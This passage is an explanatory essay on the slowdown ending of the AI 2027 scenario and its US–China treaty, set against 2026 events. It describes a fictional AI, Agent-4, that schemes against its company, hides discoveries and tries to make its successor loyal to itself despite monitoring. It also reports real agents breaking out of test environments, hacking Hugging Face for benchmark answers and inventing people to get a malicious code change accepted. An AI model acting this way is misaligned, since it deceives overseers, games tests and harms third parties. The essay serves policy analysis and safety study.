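# The US–China treaty in the AI 2027 slowdown ending

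## What AI 2027 is and when its treaty is signed

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence, running from mid-2025 to about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote and published it online on 3 April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as each uses its AI systems to build better ones. In October 2027, the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on despite signs that its best AI is working against it, and AI systems take over. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker but safer system, and in July 2028 the United States and China agree on a treaty enforced by special computer chips.

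*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more in a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that, by his team's account, got many things wrong but correctly predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Among his co-authors, Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material as a readable story.

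The AI Futures Project wrote the first period of *AI 2027*, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until it reached an ending. It then discarded that draft and started again. The web edition also credits about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis as governments and companies, and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in each of AI governance and AI technical work.

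The later events in AI 2027 have less evidence behind them. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, and AI 2027 says progress at that stage could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes. From October 2027, the period that includes the treaty, it guesses at the strategies of systems more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

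### A forecast on a condition

The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The second ending had to start with the same problems, including a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) and a dangerous concentration of power in one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that this ending was harder to write because the team was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation.

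The slowdown ending is therefore a conditional forecast. Let B stand for the world at the branching point, C for "humans keep control" and S for the slowdown story in its broad steps. The chance that S happens is then

P(S) = P(B) × P(C | B) × P(S | B, C)

AI 2027 makes a claim only about the last of the three factors, offering S as a best guess at how humans could keep control starting from B. It gives no number for any of the factors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that B has a 30% chance, that humans keep control in 30% of the worlds where B happens, and that S accounts for a tenth of the cases where they do. The whole story then has a chance of just under 1%, and it could still be the most likely of the good outcomes.

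Pointing out that a US–China treaty looks improbable is therefore not enough to fault the ending. A critic who accepts the condition that humans keep control has to describe a more probable way for that to happen from the same starting point, or argue that no way is probable enough to be called "plausible". The condition doesn't give any reason to expect the treaty either. It also creates a risk, because writers who know where a story must end may put in a step just because the ending needs it. The AI Futures Project partly concedes this in a closing note, where it calls the ending its best guess at how people could "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles, and adds that the technical assumptions about making AI safe are optimistic.

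The scenario's detail lowers its odds further. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but concrete ones give people a hypothesis to work with, even when each is unlikely. A reader can reasonably hold the authors to the order of the main steps, but details such as the 6–4 vote to slow down and the exact month of the treaty are there to make the story concrete.

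The authors also warn that they are not recommending the ending. They think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they reject many of the other decisions in both branches. They set out the deal they do recommend in a second scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, released in July 2026. It calls for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

### The position in August and September 2027

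Much of the plot depends on compute, the processing power available for training and running AI. AI 2027 measures it in H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip. In August 2027, US companies have 70% of the world's AI-relevant compute, including OpenBrain's 20%. China has 10%, and everyone else has about 20%.

China makes up for some of this by pooling its researchers and compute. Its government has merged the country's leading AI researchers into a collective around DeepCent and is building a huge secure site, the Centralized Development Zone, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August the zone holds 60% of the country's compute, or 5 million H100-equivalents, so the national total must be a little over 8 million. Chinese spies also stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027, and DeepCent has been building on that model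 since. DeepCent is now two months behind OpenBrain.

AI 2027 uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI researchers than with humans alone. In August 2027 the multiplier is 25x for OpenBrain and 10x for DeepCent, so OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as its human staff would make in 25. The multiplier excludes compute, which accounts for the other half of AI progress and keeps growing at its normal speed. Overall progress is therefore about 13 times the normal rate at OpenBrain (half of 25 plus half of 1) and about 5.5 times at DeepCent.

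At these speeds, two months is a long way behind. OpenBrain's multiplier had already reached 10 in June, so by rough arithmetic the company has since done 20 to 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research. DeepCent, at 10x, would need two to five months to do the same, and OpenBrain would keep advancing in the meantime. China therefore has an interest in arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats that August lead nowhere.

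In September OpenBrain produces Agent-4, an AI better than any human at AI research. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, which raises the multiplier to about 50x. Agent-4 is misaligned and secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself rather than to OpenBrain. Some of the company's researchers suspect this and write a memo.

### From the leak to the election

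The slowdown ending begins with that memo. The steps below follow the AI Futures Project's calendar and use these names. The Oversight Committee is the joint body of company leaders and government officials that runs OpenBrain from October 2027. Safer-1 to Safer-4 are the models OpenBrain builds after the slowdown. DeepCent-2 is China's superhuman AI in mid-2028, which secretly serves its own goals. Consensus-1 is the AI that the American and Chinese systems design together to enforce the treaty.

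| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks the memo on Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. |
| October 2027 | The White House sets up the Oversight Committee. |
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and, on further evidence, shuts it off. |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain builds Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Its multiplier is 20x, against 70x for Agent-4. |
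| November 2027 | The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five trailing US companies. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. |
| December 2027 | American and Chinese diplomats discuss a deal and reach none. The United States tightens export controls and orders tracking devices into chips. |
| January 2028 | OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is aligned. DeepCent settles for a quick and unproven safety method. |
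| February 2028 | Safer-3 reaches 200x and DeepCent-1 reaches 150x. The President rejects a compromise with China and chooses to race. |
| March 2028 | The Oversight Committee grants both US parties equal access to Safer-3 for the election campaign. |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is superintelligent: far better than the best humans in every domain. |
| May 2028 | The President announces superhuman AI. Both countries are mass-producing robots, many of them weapons. |
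| June 2028 | At a summit the Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. The Chinese do not believe them. |
| July 2028 | DeepCent-2 and Safer-4 strike a private bargain and draft a public treaty to cover it. Both governments accept the treaty. |
| August 2028 | Chip factories switch to chips that run only treaty-compliant AI, and both sides begin to replace their old ones in step. |
| September 2028 | The Vice President, who trailed badly in March, leads the presidential race by five points. |
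| October 2028 | The new chips are a significant minority of the total. |
| November 2028 | The Vice President wins the election. |

The December 2027 talks in AI 2027 end in "Nothing", so the two countries sign no treaty that year. Readers often date the treaty to late 2027, an easy mistake because the chapter for that month is titled "A U.S.-China Deal?" and contains a long list of ways to check that each side keeps its word.

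The chip measure of that month is separate from the treaty. The United States alone orders manufacturers to fit all chips with tamper-resistant hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), devices in or around an AI chip that report or limit what the chip does, in this case including location tracking. China has agreed to nothing, and Washington tightens export controls at the same time, so the order is a move in the race with China. A treaty comes only seven months later, after three more generations of American AI (Safer-2, Safer-3 and Safer-4). At the election in November, the treaty's chips still make up only part of the total.

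### What has happened to the dates

The authors say that 2027, the year in the title, was their mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work). Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were later. A median falls later than the mode when a forecast peaks in the near future and has a long tail of later dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, and it moved to 2028 about two months before publication.

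Around the end of 2025 the team released a new forecasting model, and the median forecasts moved later. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Several newspapers reported the change as a retreat from 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that this compared an old mode with a new median or model output and so overstated the shift, which for Kokotajlo was between two and three years. That is still a large change in nine months, and Kokotajlo had written in November 2025 that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

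The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, deals mainly with an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that the length of coding task AI systems can handle was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had assumed before. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the standard he thought an automated coder must meet. The medians for AI that matches top experts moved about a year and a half earlier.

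The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update gives slightly shorter timelines again. It now estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, using the length of coding tasks, the growth of AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. The other two methods give similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring at best, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit that they may have unintentionally leaned towards their existing views.

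According to the August update, events seem to be moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months, close to the six in the scenario for mid-2026, and the authors still consider 12% a reasonable figure for China's share of compute. But they see no sign that Beijing has merged its AI companies into one project, which in the scenario keeps DeepCent close behind OpenBrain. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the summary of a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) date to 27–28 July 2026.

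A change of a year or two matters more to the slowdown ending than it would to most forecasts, because one date in it cannot move. The United States elects a president in November 2028 whatever happens in AI. In the scenario coding becomes fully automatic in March 2027, the leak follows seven months later and the treaty sixteen months later. If those intervals hold and only the starting date changes, the calendar shifts like this (the dates are simple arithmetic on the authors' figures):

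| Coding fully automated | Leak | Treaty | Next presidential election after the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 (the scenario) | October 2027 | July 2028 | Four months later |
| Mid-2027 (75% of the scenario's pace) | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Within weeks |
| Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Early 2029 | Autumn 2029 | Three years later |
| Mid-2030 (Lifland, April 2026) | Early 2031 | Autumn 2031 | One year later |

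These dates are probably too early. The scenario's milestone, a "superhuman coder", is somewhat more demanding than the automated coder. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's speed, the sixteen months would become about 21.

On Kokotajlo's April median, the leak would come at about the time a new president takes office, and the treaty would fall in that president's first year. Neither the bargain between the two AI systems nor OpenBrain's compute advantage depends on the election, though a few more years could change China's share of compute. The election does affect the American politics around the treaty. AI 2027 gives public support for a deal as one reason both governments accept it, and in the United States that support forms during a campaign in which the Vice President is trailing and voters want AI to stop. A president with three years left to serve would feel less of that pressure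 and have more time to bargain.

In the August update, the authors now state that their forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it. In the slowdown ending, that assumption stops holding in October 2027. Their medians can help date the events leading up to the vote, but they can't be used to estimate how long a government-run OpenBrain would take to rebuild its AI, or how soon after that the two countries would reach an agreement.

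## October 2027: from a leaked memo to a vote to slow down

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the vote that opens the slowdown ending follows from suspicions within OpenBrain about its model Agent-4. In September 2027 Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, finds odd patterns in Agent-4's work on AI safety. Tools that read an AI's internal activity also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. Each sign could be harmless, because large AI systems often behave strangely and the tools raise many false alarms, so the researchers who write the memo base their case on all the signs together. They also have experimental evidence that OpenBrain's current methods would not reliably detect a model working against the company or train it to stop, though this doesn't show that Agent-4 is such a model.

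The safety team's colleagues reply that the tools and tests are prone to false alarms. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure data centres with Agent-3 watching it. But Agent-4 already runs the company's network security and is much smarter than its monitors, which weakens this second argument. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but do nothing, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

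Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI scheming like this. They are unsure how hard a real company would look, or how much sabotage an AI would need to commit to get a successor loyal to itself, and Agent-4 is already somewhat better than people at coding and AI research. This doubt applies equally to both endings because the memo comes before the story splits. It lowers the odds of reaching the branching point, but doesn't change how likely the slowdown is once the company has caught Agent-4.

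### The leak and the backlash

In October a whistleblower passes the memo to the *New York Times*. At the start of the year only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials had full knowledge of the company's best model, and about ten of those researchers worked on alignment. The leak happens despite a security drive in May, under the company's defence contract, that pushed out some staff who sympathised with AI safety, partly for fear that they would talk.

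Besides the memo, the newspaper's story covers tests showing that Agent-4 is extremely skilled with biological weapons and persuasion and can do most white-collar work. The public was already hostile. In July, 25% of Americans approved of OpenBrain and 60% disapproved. AI now does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by about a percentage point in a year, though it is still within its historical range. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the anger. In a Gallup poll, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's biggest problem, putting it at the top of the list for the first time.

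Much of the public's anger in AI 2027 has nothing to do with misalignment. After the vote, some people want AI shut down and others want to race faster. Some blame the government, while others beg it to step in. The White House is under heavy pressure, but the public isn't united behind any particular policy.

America's allies are angry that Washington has not kept them informed. Britain had an agreement with OpenBrain to see its models before deployment, but the company counted only release to outside customers as deployment, so British officials at first had no access to the models it used internally. In August the White House gave Britain and its other closest intelligence partners limited access to Agent-3. After the leak, they learn that Agent-3 was already out of date. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a "rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, with India,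 Israel, Russia and China joining in. The summits have no effect on later events in the story, and the eventual treaty is between only the United States and China.

### What Congress does and doesn't do

Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. Congress later passes a few COVID-style relief payments for workers who have lost their jobs, but it passes no law that halts or slows Agent-4, and it doesn't ask the President for a treaty. The story includes no Senate vote on the July 2028 treaty, although the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a formal treaty. Presidents often avoid that requirement with executive agreements, and the AI Futures Project doesn't say whether this treaty is one.

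Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the omission of Congress and the courts in a note to an earlier chapter. They consider both too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. Only the White House can do so, and it can also help the company, for example by overriding state laws or holding back competitors. OpenBrain therefore works to keep the President on its side.

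Congress still has some indirect influence. In March 2028 the Oversight Committee gives both parties equal access to Safer-3, partly because its members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee decides the election. That September the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, which is also the reason AI 2027 gives, and most voters accept this.

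The backlash can therefore affect policy only through the executive branch. In the scenario, subpoenas and hostile polls matter because they frighten the President's staff, who were already nervous.

### A committee created by contract

Officials have been surprised for the past year by the speed of AI progress. By October they worry that OpenBrain's AI may be working against the company, that OpenBrain may become too powerful, and that voters are losing their jobs. The White House responds to all three concerns by amending OpenBrain's Defense Department contract to set up the Oversight Committee. The contract, in place since 2026, is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form that avoids most of the usual procurement rules.

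This route needs no new law, but it needs OpenBrain's agreement. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but gives up the idea after employees protest, so the people who built Agent-4 keep their seats on the committee that decides what to do with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they chose this type of contract to be concrete and aren't at all confident it is the most likely one. The committee's power to stop a model matters more to the plot than the legal basis for that power, which could also have been a statute or an emergency order.

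The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are passing in weeks, that the whole project depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4. Other researchers and executives call the evidence inconclusive. They argue that a slowdown would give up America's two-month lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. The chief executive claims to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring for Agent-4, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

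A treaty with China comes up in the American debate as an objection to slowing down, but the committee votes to slow down without one. Its fallback is a plan the White House drew up in August to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American rivals if the US lead came under threat. The President puts a version of that plan into effect in November.

Both sides accept that the evidence is incomplete but disagree about how to act on it. The executives argue for continuing by comparing the risk of losing control to Agent-4 with the risk of losing to Beijing, which only makes sense if DeepCent's AI would obey Beijing. DeepCent has built its systems on a stolen OpenBrain model and has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August. In the story its AI does turn out to be misaligned, so a Chinese victory would also have handed control to an AI. The committee can't know this in October,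 but a member who took the researchers' argument seriously would have had reason to apply it to DeepCent too.

### The same leak, the opposite vote

The AI Futures Project's two endings share the memo, the leak, the subpoenas, the committee and the arguments, and diverge only at the vote.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 inside the company | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
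| Action on Agent-4 | Changes to its written rules and some retraining | The committee cuts the shared memory that lets copies coordinate |
| Effect on the evidence | The warning signs go away, but the problem remains | Isolated copies give contradictory answers, and the company shuts Agent-4 off |
| People working on alignment | The worried researchers lose the debate and can only hope | Several dozen outside experts join, which makes the team about five times as large |
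| November 2027 | China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, and the President refuses | The President merges OpenBrain's American rivals into it |

Even in AI 2027, a leak that enrages the public is not enough to produce a slowdown. The vote is 6–4 in both endings but in opposite directions, so two of the ten members have to change sides. If only one had, the vote would have been a tie. The AI Futures Project attributes the decision to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public pressure is equally strong in the race ending, so the difference must lie mostly in how frightened a couple of members are and whether they believe that quick fixes have solved the problem.

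In the race ending, too, public support isn't enough to secure a deal. In November 2027 China's leader fears that America could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have scared him with a case for misalignment. He asks for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans want talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning, and he carries on.

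The authors found the race ending most plausible, which suggests that they would bet on the committee voting to continue. In another note, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that most people they had talked to at leading AI companies didn't expect to need a slowdown at all.

The vote matters because the proof against Agent-4 comes only afterwards. Once Agent-4's copies can no longer coordinate, the enlarged team questions older versions of it separately about the same research. Their answers conflict, and OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries it wanted to use to make its successor loyal to itself. Members who wanted firm evidence before agreeing to a slowdown would never have got it, because in the race ending Agent-4 becomes more careful after its narrow escape.

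### July 2026: a break-in instead of a memo

In July 2026, about fifteen months before the scenario's leak, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

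According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their agents had left test environments and hacked into other companies. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, then published a report on its own tests. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it.

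In these incidents, unlike the Agent-4 affair, nobody has to infer from odd readings that something happened, because real companies found intruders in their systems. But they are much weaker evidence of the AI's aims. According to Fortune, the agents at Hugging Face were cheating on a test. Agent-4 plans months ahead to control its successor, and the researchers fear it will take over from the people in charge. A politician in 2026 could treat the break-in as an accident and ask for better test security. The memo in *AI 2027* raises the harder question of whether to keep using the company's best AI at all.

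In the scenario, the public learns about Agent-4 from a whistleblower, because the company and the government have both kept it secret. In 2026, a victim noticed first, and the developers then published accounts of their own failures. Britain's institute was also testing leading models and publishing the results, whereas the scenario's British officials get only limited access to Agent-3, which is out of date by the time of the leak. According to MINT Research, OpenAI also said it would bring together national AI institutes, outside evaluators and other companies to discuss how to run risky tests. An ally with its own evidence has less reason to feel deceived, which removes one source of the anger in the scenario.

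### Employees ask for help, and companies pause

The closest real-world parallel to the memo is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that Fortune covered on 29 July. More than 1,300 employees of almost a dozen AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

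In the scenario, a handful of safety researchers write a secret memo and their leaders hesitate. In 2026, some of the leaders signed a letter publicly. Kokotajlo and Lifland had found that company staff thought nobody would need to slow down, but a sizeable group had clearly changed its mind. The letter asked for less than the OpenBrain researchers did. Its signers wanted to be able to slow down later, and they did not ask any company to switch off a particular model. Experts told Fortune that no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals, so staff wanted neutral rules that the government could verify and apply to everyone at once.

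IFP, a Washington policy institute, examined the case for such "pacing" and found that some preparation was worthwhile, although how much automated research would speed up AI is still poorly understood. It also warned that the term could cover many different policies. OpenBrain's committee is voting on one model, but a government that wanted to act on the letter would first have to decide what to slow.

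Some observers doubted the companies' sincerity. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a New York legislator who said the technology industry had long made public appeals while paying lobbyists to work against them. The companies were also speeding up their work while asking for a slowdown. That same week, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

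They did, however, pause some work. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and again, more broadly, in September. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks. MINT Research reported that Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills, also paused the evaluations in which its own incidents had happened. No court or regulator had ordered these pauses, and no agreement with China covered them.

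Like OpenBrain's slowdown, the 2026 pauses were unilateral. They weaken the argument of the executives on the committee, who treat any slowdown without a treaty or sabotage as a surrender, because companies under heavy competition accepted short delays without either. But the pauses set those companies back far less than the slowdown in the scenario sets back OpenBrain, which gives up more than two-thirds of its research speed. By December, DeepCent has caught up. A pause of a few weeks that ends with the same model back in training is closer to the chief executive's compromise of more monitoring at almost full speed than to the option that wins the vote.

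OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. In the scenario, the company shares that decision with government officials, and four of the ten committee members vote against slowing down.

### Washington's answer in 2026

Congress reacted quickly, but almost entirely with requests. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet Senator Mark Warner (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). On 3 August, the House cybersecurity panel asked Altman for a briefing (Reuters, 2026, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*). A week later, 51 House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

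A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September 2026. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation to appear. As Liu (2026) recounts in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause, and senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain's executives argue behind closed doors that it would. Congress sends subpoenas in the month of the leak, whereas Altman was only invited to the 2026 hearing and could decline.

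Regulators and courts were more active than *AI 2027* predicted. At the end of September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies. On 29 September, Liu reports, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI called that suit unfair.

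Courts and states play no part in OpenBrain's slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland may prove right about the courts, since a lawsuit can take years and the AI project in their scenario advances within weeks. But at the pace of AI development in 2026, a lawsuit filed in September can still affect the next model.

Real events differ most from the scenario in the White House's response. In the scenario, frightened officials put themselves inside the company. When President Trump postponed an order on AI oversight, he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to JBizNews' *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*. An order he signed in June provides for voluntary testing before release. In late September, after the break-in, the letter and the first pauses, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

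On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, focused on internal and external safety auditors, and leaving open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, the accord lets a president tell a worried public that someone is now checking. Its auditors can report a problem, but nobody in Washington obtained the committee's power to cut off a model's memory the same day in 2026.

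The government has the kind of contract that the scenario uses, since OpenAI works for the Defense Department. But the limits Broadband Breakfast lists in OpenAI's contracts restrict the department, barring it from using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. To create an Oversight Committee through these contracts, the government would have to add terms that restrict OpenAI, and OpenAI would have to accept them.

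Congress set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense in the defence act signed in December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The committee meets quarterly, studies where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law applies mainly to the government and gives the committee no vote on what a private company does. The scenario's committee, by contrast, has great power but no statute behind it.

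### The public and the next Congress

Public opinion has moved some way towards the scenario. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. This is hard to compare with the scenario's 20%, because AP-NORC measured agreement with a criticism of AI, while Gallup asks people to name the country's biggest problem without any prompt. Someone may believe that AI is moving too fast and still answer "prices". The poll does suggest that a leak like the one in the story would reach a public ready to believe it.

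A new group called Irreplaceable is trying to turn this mood into a demand to halt all frontier AI development. It began its campaign in the first week of December with a budget of at least a million dollars, and modelled it on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that when support for unrestrained development broke, it would break "dramatically". IFP worries that a backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. The scenario avoids this problem because unfocused public anger puts pressure on ten people who have a precise question to decide. A legislature under the same pressure could easily choose a blunter measure that did nothing about the model the researchers feared.

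Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, almost six months after the break-in. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, collect what lawmakers plan to investigate. Most of the statements they recorded in the last ten days of November were about Nvidia and how its chips reached China. Senator Maggie Hassan promised hearings on AI safety in the new Congress after government auditors, at her request, tested four leading chatbots and all four gave information useful for planning attacks (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the auditors had tested an older model.

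Proposals in the real Congress go further than anything Congress passes in the scenario. AP reports that they include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers haven't agreed on which of these to adopt, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

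If the scenario's leak came in October 2027, the opposition party would hold both chambers of Congress and could call OpenBrain's executives and researchers within days, so the subpoenas are among the more believable steps. A law to stop the company would be much harder to pass, because it would need either the President's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. A president who took Trump's position of September 2026 would refuse to sign, and he would also choose the officials who sat on any Oversight Committee.

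## November and December 2027: why the first talks fail

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the vote to slow down, and by December DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's. In the meantime, the President has given OpenBrain most of its American rivals' compute. This protects the company against DeepCent, but it also convinces Beijing that time is running out.

### How OpenBrain comes to hold half the world's compute

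In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, against the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain. He effectively shuts down their most advanced AI projects and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, this step is politically and legally possible because the rivals' leaders cooperate. The law alone would not be enough, and without their cooperation the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare". The leaders file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute, though they could demand enormous ones. In return, they and much of their staff join the merged project. Five to ten technology executives now sit on the Oversight Committee beside five to ten government officials, including the President. The executives want to keep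 their power. They also trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does, and joining lets them watch the project.

| Holder | Share of world compute, August 2027 | Share after the November sale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other US owners | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 20% |

America still has 70% of the world's compute, but OpenBrain's advantage over China grows from 2:1 to 5:1. The 20% that America holds outside OpenBrain is in small clusters, does critical work elsewhere or would be too hard to secure. OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent is even larger, because in August DeepCent could use only about three-quarters of China's compute. If China still has a little over 8 million H100-equivalents, OpenBrain's half of the world total is about 42 million.

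The real AI industry has developed in a way that would make this step harder. In the scenario, the models that OpenBrain's rivals release in July 2027 only approach what OpenBrain had in January. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that a few American companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagines a 2027 in which two strong rivals trail OpenBrain by one month. An executive whose company is one month behind gives up far more by accepting a token payment, and has more reason to go to court.

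Close rivals would also weaken the case for choosing OpenBrain. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model after the October vote, so a rival one month behind would probably have the most capable AI in the country by November. A president who mainly wanted to stay ahead of China might send the compute to that rival, whose model might be misaligned without anyone having noticed.

### Why China wants a deal

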